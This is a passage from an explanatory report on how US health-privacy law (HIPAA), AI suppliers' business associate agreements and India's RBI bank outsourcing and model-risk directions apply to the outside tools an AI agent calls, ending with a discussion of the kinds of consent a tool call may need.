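HIPAA's conduit exception covers services that only carry PHI from one place to another, like the postal service. HHS's *Can a CSP be considered to be a “conduit”* limits it to companies that provide only transmission, with no storage beyond what the transmission temporarily requires. The phone network that carries the clinic's text messages qualifies, but the messaging company doesn't, because it keeps patients' numbers, schedules the reminders and probably logs the replies. An ordinary tool server doesn't qualify either, because its purpose is to act on the request. A gateway that passes tool calls along comes closer, but if it keeps copies for later review, it is storing PHI and needs a contract.

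HHS treats cloud companies that store encrypted PHI as business associates even if they have no key to it, because they "maintain" PHI and the definition doesn't require them to look at it. HHS softened this in 2016 by saying that the duties of such "no-view" services are flexible and scalable, according to Healthcare Innovation's *OCR Offers Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*. But a cloud company may still have to control access to the systems it runs. A toolmaker therefore gains little by promising that it encrypts everything, and most tools can't be no-view services anyway because they have to read their inputs.

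HIPAA's restrictions apply to information that identifies a patient or could reasonably do so, which leaves a narrow exception for de-identified data. Under Section 164.514, a clinic can show that its data is de-identified by removing eighteen kinds of identifier or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Deleting the patient's name is not enough, because the eighteen identifiers also include phone numbers, street addresses and dates of care more specific than the year, which a scheduling tool typically needs.

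If the clinic runs the software itself and the PHI stays inside the clinic, the software's developer is not a business associate. HIPAA defines a disclosure as a release of information outside the entity that holds it, and the developer receives no PHI. The developer does become a business associate if it logs in to fix a fault and can see patient records while doing so.

The treatment exception covers one healthcare provider sending PHI to another for a patient's care. If the clinic's agent books a patient with a cardiologist through a tool that the cardiologist's practice offers, the practice isn't the clinic's business associate. The software company that runs the tool for the practice is probably the practice's business associate, so the practice needs the contract with that company. A software company whose tool helps with treatment can't use this exception unless the company is itself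 a healthcare provider.

HIPAA generally doesn't cover PHI once it is in an app the patient has chosen, because the company behind the app is acting for the patient rather than the clinic. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions* (2026) describes one such app, a preview that lets consumers connect their health records and ask about lab results, and advises IT leaders to treat it as a consumer product. But a company that offers personal health records to patients on a clinic's behalf is a business associate, even if its app is similar. Coverage therefore depends on whom the company acts for, which patients may find hard to tell from the screen.

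### The five connection types in appointment scheduling

The clinic's agent reads free slots from the clinic's own calendar. If the calendar is on the clinic's machines, this call involves no business associate. Many clinics rent their calendar as an online service, and the company that hosts it is a business associate whether or not the clinic uses an agent. In either case, if an outside company runs the agent's model, that company receives the calendar entries along with the rest of the model's working text and must also be part of the chain of contracts.

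The open-source connector that opens patient records on the clinic's machines is easier to classify than free software was under the bank guidance. The volunteers who write it never receive PHI, so they are not business associates. But the connector might send its maker error reports that contain pieces of patient records. If the maker uses those reports to support the clinic, it is a business associate without a contract. If it uses them only to improve its own product, the clinic has probably made an unlawful disclosure. The clinic therefore needs to find out what the connector sends before using it with patient records.

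The messaging company is a business associate under its own contract with the clinic, which is the case HIPAA handles best. The clinic still has to watch for changes to the company's tools. Suppose the contract allows the company to use PHI for appointment reminders, and the company then adds a tool that asks patients about their symptoms. The first requirement on the HHS list is that the contract state the permitted uses, so the agent shouldn't call the new tool until somebody has checked that the contract covers it.

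The supplier has to sign a business associate agreement with the transcription company, and HHS can penalise the supplier if it hasn't. The clinic's own liability depends largely on what it knew. Patients have more legal protection here than a bank's customers have in the equivalent case, because the binding security standards for banks cover only companies that serve the bank directly. But if a patient's phone call leaks, the clinic may be no better than a bank at naming the companies that handled it.

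#### The travel-time tool

The agent finds a tool in a public registry that estimates travel time, and sends it the patient's home address, the clinic's address and the appointment time. There is a good case that this query contains PHI. The clinic took the home address from a patient's file, the query relates to an appointment for care, and an address and an arrival time give a reasonable basis for identifying someone who lives alone. The toolmaker could say that it received an ordinary route query, with nothing to show that the traveller was a patient. That is a fair point about what the toolmaker knows but a weaker argument about whether the data is PHI, because the definition concerns the information itself.

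The safer reading is therefore that the query contains PHI. On that reading, the toolmaker became a business associate, with duties under federal health law, when it received the query, and the clinic violated HIPAA by sending it without a contract. This result is slightly absurd for the toolmaker, who may be a hobbyist offering a free tool, but less so for the clinic, which could have prevented the call.

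Google's business associate agreement for its cloud services takes effect when the customer clicks to accept it, which an agent can do, so speed alone doesn't rule out a contract. But Google requires the person accepting to confirm that they have the legal authority to bind the customer and have read and understood the terms. A clinic could try to delegate that authority to software, but it would then be accepting promises about patient data that no staff member had read. Many toolmakers in a public registry will also have no such agreement to offer.

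De-identifying the data in the call doesn't help either. Under the method that removes identifiers, the most precise location a clinic may normally keep is the first three digits of a postal code, which is too imprecise for working out when a patient should leave home. The clinic could more simply text patients its address and let them use any map app they like, so that the patient, not the clinic, gives the app a home address.

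### What AI suppliers' agreements leave out

Large AI companies will sign business associate agreements, but these agreements cover only the features each company lists. Most outside tools are not listed, as the terms below show.

Anthropic publishes tables showing which features of its Claude models its agreement covers. Web search is covered. Customers may use connectors and external MCP servers, but the agreement doesn't cover sending data to third parties through them, and the customer's administrators are responsible for using them lawfully. For Claude Code and Cowork, its agent products that run on a staff member's computer, Anthropic says customers should process PHI only with features marked as covered, and it doesn't mark any type of connector or MCP server as covered.

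That includes local MCP servers. The clinic's open-source connector needs no business associate agreement under HIPAA, since nothing leaves the clinic, but Anthropic still tells customers of those two products to keep PHI out of such connectors. The default settings make this instruction easy to break, because staff can set up a local MCP server themselves unless the organisation has blocked it, whereas an administrator must switch on each ordinary connector. However, when the HIPAA settings are on, Anthropic disables Claude's suggestions of new connectors in these products, which removes one way staff could end up with unplanned tools.

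OpenAI's terms vary by product. Its *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists web search and plugins, including building plugins with MCP, among ChatGPT's covered functions. In eligible workspaces, web search uses OpenAI's own index and sends no queries to outside search companies. But OpenAI warns that a feature's availability doesn't determine whether the agreement covers a connected third-party service, so the agreement may not cover the service a plugin connects to, even though it covers the plugin feature. An agent's use of a cloud browser isn't covered.

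OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (posted July 2026) is stricter about Codex, its coding agent. The local version is eligible, but OpenAI defines it to exclude web search, connectors, MCP servers and any third-party service. The guide forbids customers to use PHI with the cloud version, but the help page lists Codex in the cloud among the covered functions. A clinic shouldn't rely on the help page without written confirmation, because the guide is part of the contract.

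Google's cloud agreement doesn't apply to PHI that a customer handles in third-party applications, and its agreement for Workspace, its office software, also excludes third-party applications and add-ons. The cloud agreement goes beyond the ten required terms in one respect, because Google accepts responsibility for its own subcontractors' work as if it had done the work itself.

According to a version of Microsoft's *Enterprise data protection* from around spring 2025, the company supports HIPAA compliance for properly configured uses of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but not for the search queries that Copilot sends to Bing. Before sending a query, Copilot condenses the user's prompt into a few words and removes identifiers of the user and the organisation. But if the user is a receptionist and the query includes a patient's name and diagnosis, removing the receptionist's identity does not protect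 the patient. For other companies' agents inside Copilot, Microsoft refers customers to those agents' own terms.

So a clinic could run the same web search in Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot but have a contract covering it in only two of them. Reception staff can't be expected to know this, so the clinic has to control these searches through its settings and not rely on training alone.

#### Whether the exclusions are fair

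For tools that the clinic picks, these exclusions mostly follow HIPAA's logic. If the clinic connects its messaging company to Claude, the clinic, not Anthropic, has delegated work to that company, so the clinic should sign the contract. Anthropic could hardly vouch for every company its customers might connect.

The argument fails when the supplier picks the tool. A supplier that sends patients' calls to a transcription company to deliver its own service has delegated part of that service. The transcription company is then a subcontractor, whatever the supplier's agreement with the clinic calls it, and the supplier must have a contract with it. The hard cases are in between, such as a tool that an outside company built, the supplier offers in its menu, and a clinic administrator switched on. In the November 2024 version of its healthcare addendum, OpenAI classes products that third parties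 offer through its services as third-party services, and forbids customers to send PHI through them. A clinic's agreement with OpenAI therefore doesn't extend to everything in the menu, and the clinic has no contract with the tool's operator unless it arranges one itself.

Exclusions can also appear further down the chain. A small company might build the clinic's scheduling agent on OpenAI's models. The clinic signs with the small company, which signs with OpenAI as its subcontractor. OpenAI's ban on third-party services then binds the small company through a contract that the clinic didn't sign and may never see. The clinic should ask the small company which model features its agreement with OpenAI covers, and compare the answer with the tools the agent calls.

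### The proposed Security Rule

HHS published a proposal to strengthen the Security Rule on 6 January 2025. According to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, it would expand the requirements for encryption and multi-factor login. Clinics and business associates would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their networks, revise their business associate agreements, and obtain written verification of safeguards from their business associates at least every twelve months.

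The proposed Security Rule changes are not yet binding. HHS moved its planned date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and changed the proposal's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). The new date is an estimate, not a legal deadline, and the existing Security Rule applies in the meantime (Clark Hill, *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*). Based on how earlier HIPAA proposals turned out, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects HHS to finalise a revised or consolidated version rather than the current text.

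For agent tools, the inventory and the map would probably help more than the yearly verification, because new companies can join the chain between verifications. A bank's yearly review of a supplier has the same weakness. To map accurately where its patient data goes, a clinic has to find the tool servers its agent calls, including any local ones that staff have added.

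## Do India's bank outsourcing directions cover an agent's tools?

India's directions on bank outsourcing cover many of an agent's tools, but less evenly than the US rules. The US bank guidance applies to business arrangements and HIPAA to patient information, whereas the directions from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, apply to work that a bank outsources. They divide that work into financial services and IT services, and leave out several common kinds of software. Two tools that receive the same borrower's details can therefore be subject to very different duties.

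### How the 2025 directions replaced the 2023 text

The *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Managing Risks in Outsourcing) Directions* (2025) took effect on 28 November 2025. They apply to commercial banks but not to small finance banks, payments banks, local area banks or regional rural banks. Other lenders, including finance companies that aren't banks, have their own parallel directions. Foreign banks with branches in India may depart from the IT chapter if the Reserve Bank accepts their explanation.

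The directions combine two older sets of instructions, one on financial services and one on IT. The IT part keeps most of RBI's *Master Direction on Outsourcing of Information Technology Services* (2023), including its test for which arrangements are important enough to regulate and most of its contract terms. The 2023 direction covered banks, the larger non-bank lenders and credit information companies in a single document.

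RBI issued the 2023 text on 10 April 2023 and gave institutions up to 36 months to bring longer-running contracts into line. The 2025 directions kept the resulting deadline of 10 April 2026. Existing IT outsourcing contracts had to comply by then or at renewal, whichever came first, and new ones must comply from the day they start. A bank that signed with a software company in 2021, and has since added that company's agent to its loan servicing, can no longer use the contract's age as a reason not to comply.

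### Continuing work that the bank would normally do

Under paragraph 6, outsourcing means using a third party "to perform activities on a continuing basis" that the bank would normally undertake itself, now or in the future. An agreement for a limited period counts as continuing, so a three-month pilot of a tool is not exempt just because it is short.

The income check in the loan-servicing example passes easily, because without the tool bank staff would have asked the borrower for payslips or telephoned her employer. The language model behind the agent is less obvious, because the answer depends on how the activity is described. "Answering borrowers' messages" fits the purpose of the definition better, and bank employees normally do that work. A supplier could argue that the bank has outsourced nothing, because hardly any bank would normally build and run a large model of its own, but that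 argument works only if the activity is "running a language model".

RBI gives no test for when an agent's use of the car-valuation tool it finds in a public registry becomes continuing, and therefore outsourcing. One call is hardly continuing use, but calling the same tool for every borrower who owns a car is continuing use in the ordinary sense. This holds even though nobody at the bank agreed to it, because the definition refers to the use of a third party and doesn't require a contract.

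### Financial services and IT services

Chapter III of the directions covers financial services that a bank outsources, such as processing loan applications, supervising loans, processing data and doing back-office work. Chapter IV covers IT services and lists seven kinds, including application development, data centres, managed security and cloud computing. Chapter III does not apply to IT services unless a paragraph of Chapter IV provides otherwise, so the bank must decide which chapter covers a tool.

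| | Financial services (Chapter III) | IT services (Chapter IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Which arrangements the chapter covers | All outsourcing of financial services | Only material outsourcing |
| Which subcontractors count | Any that does part of the outsourced activity | Those that provide material IT services specific to the bank's arrangement |
| What follows a leak of customer information | The bank notifies RBI immediately and is liable to customers for any damage | The bank notifies RBI immediately and follows RBI's instructions on incidents |
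| Special deadline for cyber incidents | None in the chapter | The bank reports to RBI within six hours of the provider detecting the incident |

RBI defines IT services as "IT services / IT enabled services /IT activities". The definition is partly circular, and almost every service now depends on IT. Taken literally, an income check would count as an IT service if the result arrived through a tool server instead of by post.

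That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of Chapter IV, which lists vendors that RBI does not count as IT service providers, starting with those "providing business services using IT". A bank should therefore classify a company by what it does for the bank rather than by how it delivers the result. The income-verification company helps the bank supervise a loan, so it probably falls under Chapter III.

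### Which IT services are material

An IT arrangement is material if its disruption or compromise could significantly affect the bank's operations. It is also material if the loss or theft of customer information, or unauthorised access to it, may have a material impact on customers.

The second condition covers tools that seem minor. If the translation company's service stopped for a day, loan officers would wait or find a colleague who reads Tamil. But the letters the company receives may describe illnesses, lost jobs and family disputes, and a leak could do borrowers real harm. On this point, the Indian test suits agent tools better than the proposed US guidance, which would no longer count effects on customers separately.

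RBI doesn't specify how many customers a leak must affect, or how badly. Each bank sets its own parameters in a board-approved policy, so two banks could classify the same tool differently. A bank also can't classify a tool by its name alone, because the classification depends on what the agent sends it, as with the car-valuation tool under the US security standards.

Chapter III has its own definition of material outsourcing, which considers factors such as reputation and the cost of the service as a share of the bank's operating costs. In this chapter, materiality affects how closely the board reviews an arrangement, but the chapter applies even to arrangements that aren't material. A tool call may cost a fraction of a rupee, but that doesn't exclude it from the chapter.

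### A narrow definition of subcontractor

For IT services, paragraph 53(4) limits "sub-contractor" to companies that provide material or significant IT services to the bank's provider. The services must also be specific to the arrangement between the bank and that provider.

It isn't clear what "specific" requires. On a strict reading, the subcontractor must do something for this bank's arrangement in particular. That would exclude most companies behind an agent's tools, since a translation company, for example, usually serves all of the supplier's customers through one system. On a looser reading, the subcontractor's service only has to be part of what the bank receives. The looser reading is more sensible, because one failure in a shared cloud system can affect many banks, but the strict one is closer to the wording.

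HIPAA avoids this problem because it applies to anyone in the chain who holds the patient's information. Other provisions in the Indian directions partly fill the gap. When two or more providers jointly deliver a complete service, paragraph 64 makes the bank responsible for understanding and monitoring the controls of every provider with access to the bank's data. The contract must also let the bank ask its provider about third parties in the supply chain, and make the provider liable for its subcontractors' performance and risk management.

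The definition applies only in Chapter IV. If the income check is a financial service, the payroll processor counts as a subcontractor as long as it does part of the outsourced activity. The chapter the bank chooses for the first company therefore also affects which companies further down the chain the directions cover.

### Software and services that the directions leave out

Paragraph 5(2) lists services to which Chapter IV does not apply, and two of these exclusions directly concern software. Item (v) excludes software, products and applications that a bank acquires "on a licence or subscription basis", such as core banking systems, databases and security products. Item (ix) excludes other off-the-shelf products, such as antivirus and email software, where the bank buys only a licence and does little or no customisation.

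These exclusions suit the program that reads payslips on the bank's own machines, because the bank has bought a product that its own staff run. A few other exclusions are more surprising. Bulk SMS providers are outside Chapter IV, so a company that texts repayment reminders for a loan-servicing agent could receive borrowers' phone numbers without being covered. Under HIPAA, by contrast, the messaging company in the clinic example is a business associate. RBI also excludes platforms from entities "such as Reuters, Bloomberg" and the payment-messaging network SWIFT, so a tool that fetches market prices could be excluded too.

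Banks now have less room to add to this list by analogy, because RBI described the list of excluded services as indicative in the 2023 text but not in the 2025 text. RBI still describes its list of excluded vendors as indicative.

#### Subscriptions and cloud services

The most serious conflict in the text concerns software that a supplier runs on its own computers and rents out by subscription, which includes many commercial agents and remote tools. Item (v) excludes applications that a bank acquires by subscription, but the same paragraph includes cloud computing among the IT services that Chapter IV covers. Paragraph 91 names software as a service, in which the client uses the provider's applications on cloud infrastructure, as a kind of cloud service. A subscription to an online agent therefore fits both the exclusion and the description of a covered service.

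A supplier that wants to be outside the directions can point out that an exclusion normally narrows the list before it. It can add that RBI lists email software as an example of an excluded product, and that many companies now rent email as an online service.

The argument for coverage relies on the rest of the chapter. Banks have traditionally installed and run core banking systems and databases themselves. Paragraph 92 sets detailed duties for banks that use cloud services, and explicitly refers to moving "critical business applications such as SaaS" to the cloud. Those duties would apply to little if paying by subscription were enough to exclude an application.

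The case for coverage is stronger, though not conclusive, where the supplier's computers hold customer information, because the materiality test is meant to address that risk. A bank that relies on the exclusion and sends borrowers' letters to an online agent without a Chapter IV contract takes a legal risk it could avoid by signing one. RBI could end the doubt with a clarification, since paragraph 98 makes its interpretation of the directions final. The conflict was already in the 2023 text, but agents make it matter more because they send customer information to so many online services.

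#### Companies that retrieve and verify data

Paragraph 53(3)(iv) excludes financial technology firms that provide "data retrieval, and data validation and verification" from the definition of an IT service provider. RBI's examples include analysing bank statements, analysing tax returns, fetching vehicle information, data entry and call centres. The income check and car valuation tools in the loan-servicing example closely resemble items on this list.

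RBI doesn't say which chapter, if any, applies to data retrieval firms. For the previous item on the list, firms that offer co-branded products with a bank, it says that Chapter III applies. A data retrieval firm could argue that the difference is deliberate. On that reading, Chapter III doesn't cover the firm because its work is IT-enabled, and Chapter IV doesn't cover it because it isn't an IT service provider.

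This argument is too broad, since it would also exempt a bank's outsourced call centre from both chapters. RBI limits the exclusion to "the purpose of this Chapter", meaning Chapter IV, and Chapter III lists data processing as an example of financial services. The better conclusion is that a firm excluded by this item has to pass Chapter III's ordinary tests, and the income-verification company does. But a bank has to work this out from three paragraphs, and RBI could fix that by adding one sentence.

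### Decisions that must stay in the bank

Paragraph 15 forbids banks from outsourcing core management functions, including internal audit, compliance, and decisions such as approving loans, explicitly including retail loans. The ban depends on which organization makes the decision, whether through a person or a program, so a bank whose own software approves a loan under the bank's own rules has not outsourced that decision.

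The borrower in the example already has her loan and wants to pay two weeks late. Agreeing to that is probably not "sanction for loans", but RBI gives loan sanction as one example of a decision-making function. Changing the repayment schedule is also a credit decision, so a cautious bank would not outsource it.

When a tool returns the borrower's earnings, the bank still makes the decision. But if the company's tool returns "eligible for deferral" and the agent grants the request on that basis, the bank would have trouble showing that it made the decision. It would have similar trouble if it let an outside supplier's agent decide each case without criteria from the bank. The bank can avoid both problems by applying its own written policy to the facts that the tools return and sending doubtful cases to an employee.

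It is unclear where assessment ends and sanction begins. RBI lists inappropriate credit assessments by a service provider among the risks a bank must guard against, so it evidently expects outside companies to make some assessments. RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J writes in Business Standard's *Making outsourcing work* (2026) that banks now outsource "even elements of credit assessment". He adds that outside tools must not weaken a bank's ability to understand and challenge the resulting judgements. That is a useful working test for an agent, but it comes from a newspaper column and isn't binding.

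### The five connection types in loan servicing

The table shows the most likely treatment of each tool if the bank in the example were an Indian commercial bank.

| Connection type | Likely treatment under the directions | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Balance lookup in the bank's own ledger | No outsourcing | An outside company hosts the ledger |
| 2. Payslip reader on the bank's machines | Excluded as licensed software | The program sends payslips to its maker |
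| 3. Income-verification company | Financial service under Chapter III | A literal reading of "IT enabled services" |
| 4. Translation company that the agent's supplier added | Subcontractor, if the directions cover the supplier | The subscription exclusion, or a strict reading of "specific" |
| 5. Car-valuation tool that the agent chose | Probably no outsourcing after a single call | The agent keeps using the tool |

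The payslip reader is easier to classify under India's directions than under the US guidance, even when the bank replaces the licensed program with a free one that volunteers maintain. The volunteers do no continuing work for the bank, which only runs their program.

The bank must carry out due diligence on the income-verification company, sign a written agreement vetted by the bank's lawyers, and review the company at least once a year. The agreement must allow RBI to carry out inspections, and the company may access customer information only on a need-to-know basis. If the company is abroad, the bank must also keep original records in India and ensure that the foreign regulator doesn't gain access to the bank's data merely because it is processed there. A bank can hardly meet these conditions for a remote tool unless it knows where the server is and who runs it.

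#### The translation company

Whether the directions cover the translation company depends on how the bank classifies the supplier that added it. If the bank subscribes to a standard agent, sets it up and uses it to do its own loan servicing, the agent is most naturally a cloud service under Chapter IV, though it is unclear whether the exclusion covers such subscriptions. If the exclusion applies to the supplier, the chapter doesn't cover the translation company either, however sensitive the letters are.

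Now suppose the supplier runs the whole service and answers borrowers in the bank's name. It is then doing the work of an outsourced loan-servicing team, which falls under Chapter III. The supplier needs the bank's approval before it brings in the translation company, and there is no materiality test. The borrower would see the same chat window in both cases, but the label in the contract could change which rules apply. A bank should therefore classify the service by who actually operates the agent, and record its reasons.

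#### The car-valuation tool

If one call to the car-valuation tool isn't outsourcing, the directions impose no duties on that call, even if the agent included the borrower's name and loan number. The US security standards and HIPAA are stricter, since one transfer can be enough to require a contract. India's data protection law may still apply, because it doesn't depend on whether the bank has outsourced anything.

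If the agent instead keeps using the tool, the bank has outsourced work without due diligence or a written agreement, and was in breach before anyone noticed the arrangement. The remedy is again a list of approved tools.

### RBI's guidance on outside models

RBI has also addressed outside AI suppliers in its guidance on models. It released a draft on 24 June 2026 and took comments until 24 July (RBI, 2026). The notice cites two earlier documents, a 2024 draft on models used in credit and an August 2025 report by a committee on responsible and ethical AI, known as the FREE-AI committee. The committee's report does not itself bind banks. RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

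RBI's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), applies to commercial banks, non-bank lenders, co-operative banks and credit information companies. Its principles cover AI, explicitly including generative models, although the draft doesn't mention agents. The revised US guidance on model risk, by contrast, excludes generative and agentic AI.

The draft defines a model broadly enough to include some tools. A model takes in data, processes it and produces results that an institution uses in its business. This includes applications and interfaces that materially affect decisions, whether or not the institution calls them models. RBI gives the example of a spreadsheet that calculates loan prices, which becomes a model once the bank uses it to set lending rates. By the same logic, the car-valuation tool is a model if its estimate influences whether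 the borrower gets more time. An income tool that estimates earnings from bank deposits also looks like a model, but one that only passes on a figure from a payroll record probably isn't.

#### What the draft asks of suppliers and tools

Paragraphs 45 to 48 cover models from third parties. The institution is responsible for the results, and before using a model it must assess the provider's credibility, the soundness of the method and the quality of the data. It should do its own validation even if the provider supplies a certificate. Contracts should give the institution enough technical documentation to validate the model, grant audit rights to the institution and its supervisor, and provide for continuity and exit. If a provider of an AI model won't disclose enough, the institution should take measures such as limiting the model's use.

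These principles have no exclusion for subscriptions. An online agent that falls outside Chapter IV of the outsourcing directions would still contain a third-party model, so the institution would have to validate that model and seek suitable contract terms. The principles apply only to models, however, so the bulk SMS company is still not covered, because sending a message involves no model.

Under paragraph 53, institutions should consider three risks from important third-party AI models and the data and components they depend on: reliance on a small number of providers, risks in the supply chain, and changes in behaviour after a provider's update. The last fits agents well because a model update could lead the agent to choose different tools, or to include more of the borrower's story in a request, even if the tools stay the same.

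Paragraph 58 is the closest the draft comes to describing a tool call. It calls for controls on risks from "external interfaces or APIs or integration pipelines with third-party components or systems". An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules one program follows to request something from another, and tool servers are commonly built on APIs. The paragraph gives the institution a reason to control every connection its agent uses, but it doesn't specify the controls or address who operates the system at the other end.

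The draft would also indirectly rule out an unplanned valuation tool, because an institution should not use any model missing from its inventory. An agent that picks such a tool from a public registry would break this principle on the first call, even though that call probably isn't outsourcing.

#### How much force the guidance has

The draft mostly uses "should" where the outsourcing directions use "shall", and RBI's directions prevail if the two conflict. The draft is therefore more useful for filling gaps than for settling the disputes over classification. EconoTimes reports that the final version still holds institutions accountable for outside models and still calls for independent validation, even when a provider gives assurances. According to the same report, it also calls for human oversight with the power to override or switch off an AI system. A bank should check the final wording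 before relying on the draft's paragraph numbers in a contract.

RBI has indicated that further requirements for AI may follow, without giving a timetable. In a speech reported in Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), Deputy Governor Swaminathan argued that agents require banks to think beyond conventional model governance. He said that banks must be able to establish what an agent may do and enforce those limits, and that customers need ways to restrict or withdraw an agent's authority. His examples mainly involve a customer's own assistant moving money, but the two demands on banks apply equally to a bank's agent choosing among tools.

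A separate proposal could matter more for the single call that isn't outsourcing. In July 2026 RBI published a draft data governance framework for banks and other lenders that includes arrangements for sharing data with third parties, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). A rule based on data sharing could apply to the car-valuation tool without anyone first deciding whether the tool was doing the bank's work, although much would depend on whether one automated request counts as an "arrangement".

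## Who must consent before an agent uses a tool?

Up to four parties may have to approve an agent's tool call, and each approval is called "consent". The bank or hospital may have to approve the company that supplies the tool. The customer or patient may have to agree to the use of their data. An employee may have to approve the call on screen, and the holder of an online account may have to give a program access to it. Regulators mostly write rules about suppliers and personal data, but agent software mostly collects on-screen approvals and account permissions, so an institution can collect many approvals without getting the one the law requires.

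### Four acts called consent

| Act | Who gives it | What it settles | Example from loan servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontractor approval | The institution | Whether a supplier may bring in another company | The bank lets its agent's supplier use a translation company |
| Customer or patient consent | The person the data describes | Whether the institution may use or share the data for a purpose | The borrower agrees to a check of her earnings |
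| Call approval | An employee at the screen | Whether one tool call goes ahead | A loan officer clicks "Allow" before the agent requests the earnings |
| Account access | The account holder | Which parts of an online account a program may use | The loan officer lets the agent read her work mailbox |

Agents usually get account access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without the account holder's password. The account holder sees a screen listing the permissions the program requests. If she accepts, the program receives a token, a digital credential limited to those permissions. Some tool servers send users on to another company's login. Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires such a server to get the user's approval on its own consent screen first.

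Suppose a doctor clicks "Allow" to let the clinic's scheduling agent read her calendar. The agent can now see the name of every patient she treats. She holds the account, but she can't consent for her patients, and she probably has no authority to sign a contract with the toolmaker for the clinic.

The other acts aren't interchangeable either. If the toolmaker works for the clinic, a patient's signature doesn't replace the business associate contract. A bank's approval of a translation company doesn't settle whether a particular letter should go there, and a loan officer who clicks "Allow" hasn't reviewed the company's security.

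One screen can sometimes collect two of these consents. For example, a borrower who links her own payroll account through OAuth is both the account holder and the person the data describes, so she can give both consents on the same screen if its wording also meets the privacy law that applies to her.

### Approving a supplier's subcontractors

India has the strictest rule. Under paragraph 4(2) of RBI's outsourcing directions, a contract for an outsourced financial service must require the provider to get the bank's approval before subcontracting any of the work. Before approving, the bank must review the subcontracting arrangement and make sure it complies with the chapter on financial services. Paragraph 34(iv) lists this approval among the key terms of the contract.

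A bank would have trouble meeting this rule with a clause that approves all future subcontractors in advance, because it would have no arrangement to review. A clause that treats thirty days' silence as approval is also risky unless someone at the bank does the review in that time.

Paragraph 69 applies the approval clause to contracts for IT services. The duty to review is in the rules for financial services, but paragraph 34(iv) refers back to it, so the better reading is that the duty applies to IT services too. The bigger problem is that the definition of an IT subcontractor is narrow, so a supplier could argue that its translation company needs no approval. The bank can avoid this dispute by defining a subcontractor in its contract as any company that receives the bank's customer data.

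US bank guidance only suggests such terms. Under the Federal Reserve text, a bank "may want to" address when a supplier must give notice of a subcontractor and whether particular subcontractors are prohibited. The bank should also consider requiring its consent to any subcontracting and reserving the right to end the contract without penalty if the supplier breaks these terms. The text separately suggests a term on whether the supplier may let other entities access customer data. That term may be the most useful for agent tools because it applies even if the parties disagree about who counts as a subcontractor.

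HIPAA requires a contract at every level of subcontracting but doesn't require the clinic to approve anyone below its own supplier. A transcription company with a proper contract can start receiving patients' calls before the clinic has heard of it. Suppliers can add tools quickly under this rule because they can sign the contract the same day, but the clinic has no chance to refuse unless it has negotiated an approval clause.

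### When customers and patients must agree

#### Patients under HIPAA

HIPAA doesn't require a clinic to get patients' consent for most appointment scheduling, though the clinic may ask for it. Section 164.506 of the Privacy Rule lets a clinic use and disclose PHI for treatment, payment and healthcare operations, which include much of the work of running a clinic. A company that does such work for the clinic can rely on the same permission once it has a business associate contract.

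Most other uses need an authorisation under section 164.508, a signed document that describes the information, identifies who may disclose and receive it, states the purpose and gives an expiry date or event. Marketing generally requires one, as does selling PHI. The patient can revoke the authorisation in writing, and the clinic usually can't make treatment depend on signing it.

The transcription company may therefore turn patients' calls into text for the clinic without asking the patients. Keeping identifiable recordings to train a product it sells to others is no longer the clinic's work, so the clinic would generally need each patient's authorisation. Other laws can be stricter. Several US states require everyone on a call to agree before anyone records it, and federal rules on substance-use treatment records generally require the patient's written consent.

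#### Bank customers in the United States

US financial privacy law relies on notice and opt-out. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's privacy rules, a bank must tell customers what information it collects and shares. Before it shares their non-public information with an unaffiliated company, it must give them a reasonable chance to refuse. If a customer does nothing, the bank may share the information.

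Exceptions to the opt-out cover most of an agent's tools. A bank may share the information it needs to service a customer's account or carry out a transaction she requested. It may also share information with a service provider if its privacy notice describes the sharing and its contract lets the provider use the information only for the purpose for which the bank shared it. The borrower in the loan-servicing example therefore probably can't opt out of the income check.

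Using the car-valuation tool that the agent finds in a public registry is harder to justify. The bank has no contract with the tool's operator, so it can't use the exception for service providers. It would have to show that the call was part of servicing the loan, which is a weak argument for sending a name and loan number that a valuation doesn't need.

#### Bank customers in India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 goes further and requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. The person must receive a notice and then consent through a clear affirmative action. The consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

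The Act also permits some uses without consent, including using data for the purpose for which the person voluntarily provided it, as long as she hasn't objected. A borrower who writes to ask for two more weeks has arguably provided her letter so that the bank can answer it, and translating the letter is part of answering.

The bank may use another company to process the letter only under a valid contract, and it remains responsible for what that company does. If the bank relied on the borrower's consent and she withdraws it, the bank must stop processing her data and make its processors stop too. She may also ask which companies the bank has shared her data with. A bank that doesn't know which translation company its supplier uses couldn't answer her.

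Most of these duties are not yet in force. In November 2025 the government brought into force the Act's definitions and the sections that set up the Data Protection Board. It scheduled the registration of consent managers (companies through which people can manage their consents) to start a year later, and the rules on notice, consent, processors and access to start in May 2027. Until then, banks must follow older rules under the Information Technology Act. These require written consent to collect sensitive data, such as health and payment details. Before a company discloses that data to anyone else, it generally needs the person's permission or a contract term that allows it.

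Paragraph 50 of RBI's directions also requires a bank to mention in its product literature that it may use a service provider if customers have to deal with one, though the bank can describe the provider's role in broad terms. A borrower whose letter goes to a translation company deals only with the bank, so the bank probably wouldn't have to tell her about the company under this paragraph.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

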